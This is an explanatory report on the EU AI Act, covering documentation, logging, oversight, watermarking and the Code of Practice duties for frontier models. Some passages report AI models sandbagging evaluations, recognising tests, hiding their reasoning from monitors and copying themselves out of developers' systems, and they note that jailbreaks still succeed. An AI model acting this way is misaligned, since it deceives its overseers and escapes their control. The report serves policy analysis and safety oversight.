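The provider must write the technical documentation before release and keep it up to date. Annex IV lists the minimum contents, which include the system's purpose, its main design choices, the origin of its training data, signed and dated test reports, the security measures, the risk management system and the plan for monitoring the system after sale. For hiring software, the documentation would have to explain what the developers designed the ranking to reward, which an outsider could not work out from the product.

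Small and medium-sized companies may use a simplified form, which the Commission still has to draw up. The AI Omnibus extended this option to "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown the small-business category. Notified bodies, the independent assessors, must accept the form.

Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people spot risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The Article specifies log entries only for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that match faces in a crowd against a watchlist. Their logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

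Other providers have to decide for themselves which events to log. A useful log for the hiring tool would show which version of the model scored each application, what score it gave and whether a recruiter overrode it. If the log leaves out the version, nobody can reconstruct an old ranking after the model is updated.

Under the amended text that Osborne Clarke reproduces, providers must keep documentation for ten years, but logs only for a period that suits the system's purpose, with a minimum of six months unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers. A job applicant who challenges a rejection after nine months might therefore find that the general test reports still exist but the record of her own ranking is gone. An employer that expects late claims has a good reason to keep logs longer, as far as data protection law allows.

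### What a hiring tool's instructions must contain

Article 13 requires instructions for use that are "concise, complete, correct and clear" and that deployers can understand. For the hypothetical classifier that sorts job applications into suitable and unsuitable, the instructions might include the following entries:

| Required information | Possible entry for the hiring tool |
|---|---|
| Intended purpose | Helps recruiters sort applications for office jobs; unsuitable for rejecting anyone automatically |
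| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | 94% correct on 10,000 ordinary applications; 71% when testers could replace up to three words in each |
| Circumstances that affect performance | Less accurate on scanned CVs; hidden text can change the result |
| Foreseeable risks, including from misuse | Qualified applicants may lose interviews if recruiters read only the applications marked suitable |
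| Performance for particular groups | 60% correct under attack for applicants with foreign degrees |
| Help with interpreting the output | "Unsuitable" means a poor match with the job description, and says nothing about future job performance |
| Planned changes | The provider retrains the model every March and publishes new test results |
| Human oversight | A recruiter reads every application marked unsuitable before anyone sends a rejection |
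| Lifetime and maintenance | Supported until 2032; security updates every month |
| Logs | How to export and read the record of results and overrides |

A brochure that advertised only "94% accuracy" would leave out most of what the employer needs to know. Article 15 requires providers to declare accuracy, and Article 13 also requires them to state the levels of robustness and cybersecurity they tested. The weak result for foreign degrees might not appear, because providers must report performance for particular groups only "when appropriate". But hiring software can easily discriminate, so a provider would probably struggle to justify leaving that result out.

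### Does Article 13 require explanations of individual outputs?

Providers must make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". On a broad reading, a hiring tool must be able to show why it marked a particular application unsuitable, for example by pointing to a missing certificate. On a narrow reading, the provider only has to document what the results mean and when they are unreliable.

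Article 14 supports the broad reading because it requires overseers to be able to interpret the output correctly and to override it "in any particular situation". A recruiter who sees only the word "unsuitable" has little basis for doing either without assessing the application from scratch.

The narrow reading fits the details of Article 13 better. The instructions must describe the system's ability to provide information that explains its output, but only "where applicable". Those words would make little sense if every system needed this ability. Article 14 similarly refers to the interpretation tools "available". Compulsory explanations could also mislead recruiters, because a language model can give fluent reasons for a ranking that have little to do with how it produced the ranking.

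The narrow reading is probably right as a general rule, but documentation isn't enough for every system. If recruiters cannot use a result appropriately without knowing the reasons for it, the provider has not met the general standard, however good the manual is. A system that sorts people probably needs more explanation than one that detects a worn part in a lift.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of decisions based on the output of most Annex III systems, except those used in critical infrastructure. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then give a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. Article 26 also requires deployers to tell people that they are subject to such a system,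 so a rejected applicant should know enough to ask for an explanation. Both articles apply only to systems classified as high-risk, so applicants probably cannot rely on them before December 2027.

An employer might tell a rejected applicant that the software marked the application unsuitable and a recruiter agreed. This describes the system's role, but the applicant could fairly object that it leaves out the main elements of the decision. The employer can give the recruiter's own reasons if she read the application and had some, but if she simply followed the software, the reasons can only come from the provider's product.

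Article 86 does not oblige the provider to build software that can produce explanations. Article 13 may not either, because it ties the required transparency to the duties in Section 3 of its own chapter, and Article 86 is in a different chapter. Employers would have to insist on explanations when they buy the software.

Article 86's right to an explanation applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. Data protection law often provides it for fully automated decisions. In a 2025 case about a credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the EU's Court of Justice held that people are entitled to an understandable explanation of how the system used their data, and that a complex formula is not enough. Article 86 therefore matters most where a person formally makes the decision but relies on the software.

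### Do human overseers catch errors?

The provider can meet Article 14's requirement of effective oversight by building safeguards into the system, specifying measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret and override its output, and stop it safely. They must also be able to stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's answer. Under Article 26, the deployer must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

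For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement if they consider it disproportionate for police, migration, border control or asylum uses, where a false match could do some of the worst damage.

Awareness of automation bias does not guarantee that people will catch mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

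Experience helped, but even the experts wrongly rated more than half of the scans with an incorrect suggestion. The radiologists also wrongly rated nearly a fifth of the scans with a correct suggestion, so a human reviewer can add errors as well as remove them.

If recruiters caught errors at the same rates, they would miss between about 320 and 480 of the 600 errors the hiring tool makes in 10,000 ordinary applications. The real figure could be quite different, since recruiters do a different job under different pressures. They might catch fewer of the errors, because people tend to pay less attention when errors are rare.

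Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, but a provider could measure that share by planting known mistakes among real cases and counting how many the overseers find. With hiring software, it could also have recruiters record their own view before they see the software's result. An authority would learn more from either method than from a statement in the instructions that a human makes the final decision.

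### What Article 50 requires

Article 50 contains four duties, two for providers and two for deployers. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets them. Several duties can apply at once. For example, a company that develops an image generator and uses it to make a deepfake for an advertisement must mark the file and label the picture.

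Under Article 50(1), providers of chatbots, voice assistants and similar systems must design them so that people know they are dealing with AI. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* applies this duty to systems that hold a genuine two-way exchange with a person. No notice is necessary if the AI would be obvious to an average person who is reasonably well informed and observant, but the Commission wants this exception read narrowly. Systems that the law authorises for fighting crime are also exempt, but police chatbots that the public uses to report crimes are not.

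Article 50(2) requires providers of systems that generate or alter images, audio, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable way. They must also make a means of detection available so that people can check for hidden marks. The technical solution must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible, taking into account costs and the state of the art.

The marking duty has many exceptions. According to the European Commission, it does not cover computer code, very short outputs, messages between machines, or some strictly technical documents that stay inside a company. Standard edits such as correcting grammar or removing red-eye are also exempt, but summarising a text or removing a person from a photograph requires a mark if it changes the meaning. The Commission also exempts AI translations, which is generous because a machine has chosen every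 word.

Under Article 50(3), deployers must tell people that they are exposed to emotion recognition or biometric categorisation, such as a camera that sorts museum visitors by age. The notice does not have to state the system's purpose, although data protection law may require this.

Article 50(4) requires deployers to disclose deepfakes, which are AI-generated or altered images, audio or video that resemble existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. The Commission includes content resembling things that could plausibly exist, so a realistic picture of an invented politician taking a bribe could qualify. People must be able to see or hear the disclosure without special tools, so the deployer cannot rely on the provider's hidden mark. Evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works need only a less intrusive notice. DLA Piper's *What the EU's new Code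 of Practice means for AI-generated content transparency* (2026) gives a notice in the end credits as an example.

Deployers must also label AI-generated text they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, such as elections or health. They do not need a label if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. The reviewer has to examine the substance, so a spell-check does not count. A newspaper with ordinary editing can therefore publish AI-written articles without a label.

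Private individuals who make a deepfake for personal use don't have to label it, even if they post it on social media. Platforms that merely carry it don't have to label it either. The European Commission treats people who regularly earn money from such posts as deployers, who do have a labelling duty. For everyone else's posts, the provider's machine-readable mark may be the only sign that a picture is fake, so it is important that the mark survives.

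### The code and the guidelines

The Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with Article 50's marking and labelling duties. Six independent experts led the drafting, and more than 187 people from industry, universities, civil society and governments contributed, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. The final version came out on 10 June 2026. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents member states, have since judged it adequate.

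Signatories that provide generative systems agree to mark most content in two ways, because no single technique meets all the legal criteria. The first is digitally signed metadata, a tamper-evident record attached to the file. IPTC (2026), the news industry's standards body, notes that C2PA, an industry standard for recording where a file came from, is the only existing technology that fits this description. The second is an imperceptible watermark, a pattern in the content itself. Plain text cannot carry metadata, so one layer of marking is enough for it.

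Providers must also offer a detection tool, normally free of charge. Fact-checkers currently have to try each company's detector in turn. By 2 February 2027, signatories must have a shared way of finding the right detector, for instance through a readable pointer in the content. Signatories must also ban customers from deliberately removing marks.

Signatories that are deployers agree to place a clear label where people will notice it. They can use a free EU icon with the letters "AI" or an equivalent label. Audio starts with a spoken disclaimer, and long videos repeat the label for viewers who join late.

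The Commission's first list, just before the duties took effect, had more than 180 signatories, according to *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (European Commission, 2026). By 18 November there were 266, of which 103 had signed the provider section and 219 the deployer section. The providers include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI (European Commission, 2026). Adobe, Midjourney and Stability AI, which all offer image generators, are not on the provider list. Companies can lawfully stay outside the scheme, but they must then show by other means that their measures are adequate, and can expect more questions from authorities.

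Signing is not conclusive proof of compliance. DLA Piper points out that claimants might even use the commitments against companies in court as evidence of what good practice required.

The text of the guidelines looks final, although the date of formal adoption is unclear. On 20 July 2026 the Commission approved only their content. Formal adoption was to follow once all translations were ready, and the guidelines would apply only from then, according to the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026). By 5 November, the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) described them as adopted and offered them in every official EU language except Romanian. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of Article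 50.

### How well marks survive

Signed metadata is hard to forge, but it is easily removed. Social media platforms routinely strip it when users upload files, according to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of generative AI threats. A screenshot also removes it, as *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) points out.

Watermarks last longer, especially in images. The survey lists these results for individual methods:

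| Method | Content | Reported robustness |
|---|---|---|
| SynthID-Image | Images | Over 99% under common edits |
| Stable Signature | Images | Over 90% after cropping away 90% of the picture |
| StegaStamp | Images | Survives printing and photographing |
| Undetectable Watermarks | Text | Survives edits to about 40% of the text |
| KGW | Text | Fragile when someone paraphrases the text |

These figures come from different tests, so they cannot be used to rank the methods. They suggest that a good image watermark can survive the usual changes to a picture online. Watermarking works less well on text, and the survey notes that Google's SynthID needs long passages to work well. Signatories may restrict text detection to verified experts because it is less reliable.

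*Editing Away the Evidence* (2026) examines how invisible watermarks fail under heavier editing, when someone alters a picture with a diffusion model, the type of AI behind many image generators. It recommends using such edits to stress-test any mark inside the content. A user can easily make one by running a marked image through another generator and asking for a small change.

Marking content with both metadata and a watermark helps if the two fail for different reasons. For example, if metadata survives 20% of uploads, a watermark survives 90%, and the losses are independent, both marks disappear in 0.8 × 0.1 = 8% of cases and at least one survives in the other 92%. But an edit that damages the watermark may well strip the metadata too, in which case the second mark adds much less.

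Detectors can also raise false alarms. Suppose a platform checks a million images, of which 100,000 carry a mark. A detector that finds 99% of the marks and wrongly flags 1% of the other images would flag 99,000 marked images and 9,000 unmarked ones, so about one in twelve of its alarms would be false. Someone could also cause a false alarm on purpose by copying a watermark from one file into another, which *Media Integrity and Authentication* describes as difficult but possible. A politician could then dismiss a genuine photograph as AI-generated.

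The Commission's definition of robustness covers both "common alterations and adversarial attacks". On the available evidence, the best image watermarks largely withstand common alterations. None fully withstands adversarial attacks, because no watermark is secure against a determined attacker who knows how it works, according to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action*. Providers can still comply, since the Act requires only what is technically feasible. But compliance then depends mostly on what counts as feasible, and an authority will need up-to-date tests to judge whether a provider has done enough.

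The European Commission wants watermark detectors that anyone can use, ideally on their own device. But an attacker with such a detector can keep editing a picture until the watermark is no longer detected, and may be able to reverse-engineer the watermark from the software. Providers can limit repeated queries if the detector runs only on their servers, but then journalists and researchers depend on the company whose output they want to check.

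## Safety, security and transparency duties for general-purpose models

Articles 51 to 55 of the AI Act regulate companies that develop general-purpose AI models. All of these companies must document their models and publish some information about the training data. Companies that provide the most capable models must also test them for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties already apply, unlike the high-risk requirements, and the Commission can enforce them.

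### What every provider must document and publish

Article 53 requires providers to write technical documentation on how they trained, tested and evaluated the model. They must keep it up to date and give it to the AI Office or a national authority on request. Annex XI lists the minimum contents, and the Code of Practice includes a standard form.

Providers must also give companies that want to build the model into their own AI systems enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do and to meet their own obligations under the Act. A hiring-software company, for instance, has to state how robust its product is, which is difficult if the model's developer has told it nothing about how the model handles instructions hidden in a CV. The developer may still protect its trade secrets. If it withholds too much, the software company can complain through a channel that the AI Office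 has set up, according to the European Commission.

The third duty is to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. That law generally lets companies copy works they can lawfully access in order to analyse them by computer, unless the copyright owner has reserved this right. A newspaper might reserve it with a machine-readable notice on its website. Model providers must find and respect such reservations, using state-of-the-art technology where necessary.

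Finally, providers must publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content they used for training, following the AI Office's template. Of the four duties, only this one requires a public document. Because it is a summary, a novelist may not be able to tell from it whether a developer used her book.

A provider based outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it before releasing a model there. The representative checks that the documentation exists and keeps a copy for ten years. If it has reason to believe the provider is breaking the rules, it must resign and tell the AI Office why.

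Providers of free and open-source models do not have to appoint a representative, write the technical documentation or give information to developers who build on the model. To qualify, they must let everyone access, use, modify and distribute the model. They must also publish its parameters and information on its architecture and use. A downloadable model whose licence forbids commercial use probably does not qualify. Open-source providers still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training data, which makes sense because the published parameters do not show what that data was. The exemption does not apply if the model poses systemic risk.

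### How a model is classed as posing systemic risk

Under Article 51, a model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single calculations such as an addition or multiplication).

Developers usually estimate training compute as 6 × parameters × training tokens, where a token is a word or part of one. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction, and about four more when the training software works out how to improve it. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens therefore needs:

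6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 operations

This is 20% above the threshold, which the model would have crossed after about 8.3 trillion tokens. The formula gives these results for three hypothetical models:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | No |
| 200 billion | 10 trillion | 1.2 × 10^25 | Yes |
| 1 trillion, of which 50 billion are active for each token | 20 trillion | 6.0 × 10^24 | No |

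The last model has five times as many parameters as the second but needs half the compute, because it uses only a small fraction of them at a time. The formula also leaves out later training, in which a model may learn from huge numbers of its own answers. Since the Act counts cumulative compute, later training that added 60% to the first model's total would take it just over the threshold.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. A company that plans the 200-billion-parameter model above can do the calculation in advance, so it may have to notify the Commission before training finishes.

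The provider can argue in its notification that its model's specific characteristics make it an exception that poses no systemic risk. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, the model keeps its classification. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

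Compute has practical advantages as a criterion. Developers know it before they know what a model can do, and it is harder to understate than a test score. More compute has also tended to produce more capable models.

But the relationship between compute and capability keeps changing. Article 51 requires the Commission to update the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make it necessary. If developers learned to halve the compute needed for a given capability every year, a model that took 10^25 operations to train in 2024 would take only 2.5 × 10^24 in 2026. Developers can also make a model more capable without much training compute by training a small model on the answers of a large one, or by letting a finished model reason for longer before it answers.

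The threshold can also catch too many models. The definition of high-impact capabilities moves with the most advanced models, while the threshold stays fixed until the Commission changes it. As the most advanced models improve, more models will exceed 10^25 even though they are no longer close to the most advanced. The Commission can correct both kinds of error, but it has to examine the models one by one. Compute is a reasonable basis for deciding which models to examine first, but it is weak evidence that a particular model is dangerous and weaker evidence that a smaller one is safe.

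### Article 55 and the safety framework

Article 55 gives providers of models with systemic risk four additional duties. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. They must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents without undue delay, and ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

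The Act doesn't explain what counts as adequate. Most of the detail is in the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the chapter as the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their most advanced models.

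A company that signs the Code must first adopt a safety and security framework, which sets out how it will assess risks and decide whether they are acceptable. It must finalise the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model and at least two weeks before release. It must also give the AI Office an unredacted copy and review the framework at least once a year.

The Code names four risks that every signatory must assess:

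- *Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks*: the model makes it easier to carry out an attack, or makes an attack or accident worse.
- *Loss of control*: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- *Cyber offence*: the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, for instance by finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities automatically.
- *Harmful manipulation*: the model distorts the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

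Companies must also look for other systemic risks, such as risks to fundamental rights or public health. The Code lists characteristics that could create these risks. *Regulating AI Agents* points out that several of these characteristics, such as collusion with other AI systems, are especially relevant to AI agents.

For each of the four named risks, the company defines *risk tiers*, which must be measurable, be based on what a model can do, and include at least one tier the model has not yet reached. In a hypothetical example for cyber offence, a model might reach the lower tier when it can help a novice use known attacks, and the upper tier when it can break into a well-defended network alone. The framework states which safeguards the company will need at each tier and when it expects its models to pass the highest tier they have reached.

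The company may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, with a safety margin for mistakes in its assessment. Otherwise it must take measures such as restricting or withdrawing the model, add safeguards and assess the risks again. The Code largely lets the company decide the risk tiers, the margin and what counts as "acceptable". A rating such as "moderate" can be enough for its risk estimates, instead of a number.

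### Evaluations and outside evaluators

A test can greatly underestimate a model's capabilities if the testers don't try hard enough to bring them out. The Code therefore requires testers to use methods at least as good as those of people who might misuse the model. They should be able to test a version with as few safeguards as possible, because a model that refuses to discuss dangerous viruses may still contain detailed information about them, which an attacker could get by bypassing the refusals. Testers must also minimise the risk that the model deceives them, for example by deliberately performing badly on tests.

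The Code requires suitable time and computing power for this work and gives at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. The company must also test its safeguards against jailbreaks and against fine-tuning, which is further training that can remove a model's refusals. The fine-tuning test is especially demanding for models that anyone can download, because the company cannot stop users from retraining them.

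Signatories must generally also have independent outside evaluators test each model, with two exceptions. The first applies if the company searches early and still finds nobody qualified, in which case it must allow for the additional uncertainty. The second applies if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an existing reference model. Reference models can include ones that were on the market before the Code came out in July 2025, as long as nobody has reasonable grounds to think their risks unacceptable, so they may never have gone through the Code's assessment. This exception becomes less useful as capabilities improve, because a new model does not qualify if it scores meaningfully higher than the reference model on relevant tests.

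After release, signatories must give a sufficient number of outside evaluators free access to the model, unless it is similarly safe. They may not sue or otherwise retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and they normally may not delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

### What the AI Office gets to see

Before releasing a model, the company writes a Model Report that explains why it considers the risks acceptable and what would undermine that conclusion. The report gives the evaluation results, describes the safeguards and their limits, and includes any available reports from outside evaluators. It also describes how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months.

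The company must give the AI Office the report by the release date, with only the redactions that national security law requires. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can send a shorter version first and the full report up to 15 business days later. For its most capable models, the company must normally update the report at least every six months. The public may see only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

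The report must include at least five randomly selected examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These give the AI Office some idea of how the test worked, but five examples will usually miss rare problems. If a model cheated in 1% of test runs, five random examples would have a 4.9% chance (1 − 0.99^5) of including a run in which it cheated. The AI Office would need about 300 examples to have a 95% chance. The AI Office can request more examples. Companies must also include any that materially affect their understanding of a risk, but they can only include those they have noticed.

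### Protecting the model from theft

The cybersecurity duty in Article 55 mainly concerns preventing theft of the model, whereas Article 15 addresses attackers who manipulate a system. Someone who copies the model's parameters can remove its safeguards and run it anywhere, and the developer cannot get it back.

The Code requires each signatory to set a Security Goal, which specifies the attackers its protections should withstand. These attackers must include non-state groups roughly equivalent to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. Such groups have major infrastructure for cyberattacks but no access to the signatory. The signatory must also protect itself against insiders, which can be disgruntled employees, industrial spies or AI models that try to copy themselves out of its systems.

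The Code does not expressly name foreign intelligence services, but companies must add any other attackers they expect. The developer of a leading model could hardly claim that no government would want to steal it. A company that protected such a model only against the €1 million group would struggle to call its security adequate.

An appendix lists protective measures, such as encrypting the parameters, recording every device that holds a copy, checking the backgrounds of staff who could access the parameters, and isolating models in closed computing environments (sandboxes). Companies can replace most of these measures with others that achieve the same purpose. The security commitments do not apply to a model less capable than one anyone can already download, since a thief would gain little from stealing it.

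### Reporting serious incidents

The Code turns the Act's "without undue delay" into fixed deadlines for the first report:

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline after the company learns of that involvement |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model or the model copying itself out | 5 days |
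| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The deadlines also apply if the company suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model caused the harm. The company must update the AI Office at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved and send a final report within 60 days after that.

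Suppose criminals use a model to break into a hospital's computers and a patient dies as a result. If the developer learns of the model's role on 1 March, its report on the breach is due by 6 March and its report on the death by 11 March. If the attack also seriously and irreversibly disrupts the hospital, and the hospital counts as critical infrastructure, the first report is due by 3 March.

In practice, the developer may not find out about an incident for months. If criminals downloaded the model and ran it on their own computers, the developer has no record of what they did. The Code therefore requires companies to look for incidents in police reports, news stories and other outside sources, and to make it easy for others to report problems.

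The Act's definition of a serious incident concerns AI systems and does not explicitly list cybersecurity breaches, so the Code goes further here. Near misses have no separate reporting deadline, but they can require a company to update its Model Report. The Code applies the reporting duty throughout a model's life, but how far the Act covers internal testing is in dispute after the break-outs of 2026.

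### Who has signed, and what signing changes

By September 2026, 21 companies had signed the whole Code, according to the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the others are smaller companies to which the Safety and Security chapter may never apply. xAI had signed only that chapter, so it has to show another way that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta and the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek were not on the list.

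The Act applies equally to companies that have not signed the Code. Under Article 55, they must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. Signatories can instead rely on the Code, which the Commission and the AI Board have confirmed as an adequate way to show compliance. They should have less paperwork and be more certain of what the AI Office will expect.

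The amended text that Osborne Clarke reproduces reserves the presumption of conformity for harmonised standards and lets providers "rely on" a code until a standard is published. *Regulating AI Agents* states that following the Code also creates the presumption, which the amended text does not support. The Code itself says that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The AI Office could therefore accept that a company had taken every step in the Code and still find that it had broken the law, although it would have to explain why the Code was not enough.

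Whether a company has signed is also a poor guide to whether it will let outsiders examine it. Meta joined Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents inside those companies. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, published the assessment as *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

### What outside reviewers found

Model Reports are not normally public in full, so the best available evidence about them comes from similar documents. Anthropic published one such document in August 2026 under its own safety policy. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, it is 186 pages long and covers misaligned models (ones that pursue goals their developers did not intend), automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. A Model Report under the Code would also have to cover cyber offence and harmful manipulation.

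In METR's October review of the part on misalignment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought that Anthropic was probably right to call the risk low as of July 2026, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to the safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". This reliance on limited capabilities is worrying for the Code's approach, because such a safety case weakens as models improve.

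In November, METR questioned another of Anthropic's conclusions. The company had set an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks were low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold. The Code's risk tiers could lead to similar disagreements, because a company may define a tier carefully and still have an interest in concluding that its model has not reached it.

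The reviews also show how much outside assessments depend on access to evidence. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions. Examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would assume. The evaluators for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) saw much more, but the published text omits most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic removed it to avoid helping competitors, which is understandable but leaves readers unable to check the conclusion. The AI Office is in a better position because signatories must give it their Model Reports without such cuts.

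Some weaknesses would remain even with complete access. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one of its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. If a model behaves well because it has recognised a test, a good result reveals little about how it will behave in ordinary use.

Monitoring models in use might catch what the tests miss, but it is also getting harder. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, reports that many of the properties that make AI agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected. The institute, which tests leading models before release, wrote in a companion post that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and, when asked, can better control what their reasoning shows. The Code's drafters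 anticipated part of this by giving outside evaluators access to a model's written reasoning where it exists, and by naming less readable reasoning as an example of a change that companies should report. But a company that reports the change may have nothing to replace the lost information.

Safeguards against misuse have improved more. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, from December 2025, the time testers needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, though they still succeeded with every system they tested. Several hours of expert work may deter a casual user, but not the well-funded attackers described in the Code's Security Goal.

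*Bench-2-CoP* (2025) analysed 194,955 questions from public benchmarks and concluded that they did not provide enough evidence for the risk assessment the Code requires. Testing could look thorough because it includes many questions about bias and false statements, yet leave entire categories of risk untested. Tests released since the study appeared in August 2025 may cover more. The Code also requires open-ended testing, so a company that submitted only benchmark scores would not comply.

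### Is the Code too weak or too demanding?

Critics who want stricter rules can point to how much companies decide for themselves. The Code expects them to use the "state of the art", which it defines as going beyond best practice, but it defines best practice by what providers of these models accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) suggests that this standard could be low. It scored twelve companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria in four areas of risk management, and none scored above 50% in any area. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would still score only 54%.

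These scores do not measure compliance with the Code, and they depend heavily on the method. The study gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while another ranking it cites gave them 5% and 20%. The study evaluated the companies' written frameworks, and a company may do more or less than it writes down. Even so, the 54% suggests that companies could follow the best of their competitors and still have much left to do.

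The Code requires companies to justify their decisions to the AI Office, which can challenge them, rather than setting fixed limits. Nobody knows exactly which test score makes a model too dangerous to release, and a limit chosen in July 2025 would probably be out of date by now. But the Code's approach works only if the AI Office has people who can spot a bad argument in a long technical report.

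*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that independent auditors with secure access to confidential information check both a company's practices and its claims about safety and security. The Code requires less. Outside evaluators test the model, but nobody independent necessarily checks whether the company follows its own framework. Signatories need outside security reviews only if their own expertise is inadequate.

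Other critics think the Code is too demanding. When Meta refused to sign in July 2025, its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. xAI objected to the parts it did not sign and called the copyright rules overreach.

Meta has a point that the Code is more detailed than the Act, since Article 55 mentions neither outside evaluators nor a two-day deadline. But under Article 56, codes should cover the measures and procedures for managing systemic risks, so the legislators clearly expected more detail than the Act contains. Companies may also propose their own methods, though it is uncertain how free they are to do so, because the AI Office will probably compare any alternative with the Code.

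Companies that update their models often could face a heavy burden. If a deliberate change, such as giving a model new tools, materially undermines a company's reasons for considering the risks acceptable, the company must repeat the risk assessment and update its Model Report before releasing the change. The Code reduces this work by letting companies reuse earlier assessments that are still appropriate and letting smaller companies write less detailed reports. A large developer with frequent releases will still have to decide, sometimes within days, whether a new version differs enough to need another full assessment.

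## How technical standards turn the requirements into checkable rules

The AI Act requires a hiring tool to be appropriately robust, but doesn't specify which attacks the provider must test against or how many failures are too many. Harmonised standards are supposed to settle such questions for high-risk systems. CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards organisations, are writing them in a joint committee, JTC 21, which they set up in June 2021. The first standard completed the process in October 2026, and it covers how providers organise their work rather than how well their products perform.

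### How a standard gets its legal effect

A harmonised standard normally goes through six steps:

1. *Request.* The Commission asks the standards organisations for a standard and specifies which legal requirements it should cover.
2. *Drafting.* Experts appointed by national standards bodies agree on a text in JTC 21.
3. *Public enquiry.* The national bodies open the draft to comments from anyone with an interest in it.
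4. *Formal vote.* The national bodies vote on the final text. If they approve it, CEN and CENELEC ratify and publish it.
5. *Assessment.* The Commission checks the standard against the Act and the original request.
6. *Citation.* If the Commission is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the Official Journal, and the presumption of conformity begins.

European Commission officials follow the drafting but do not write the text or vote on it. In February 2026 the Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that seven of its officials were registered as observers in JTC 21, five of them from the AI Office unit for regulation and compliance. They explain the law to the experts and try to catch problems early. When the Commission relied on outside consultants to review standards, it often found problems only at the end and had to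 reject the text or send it back.

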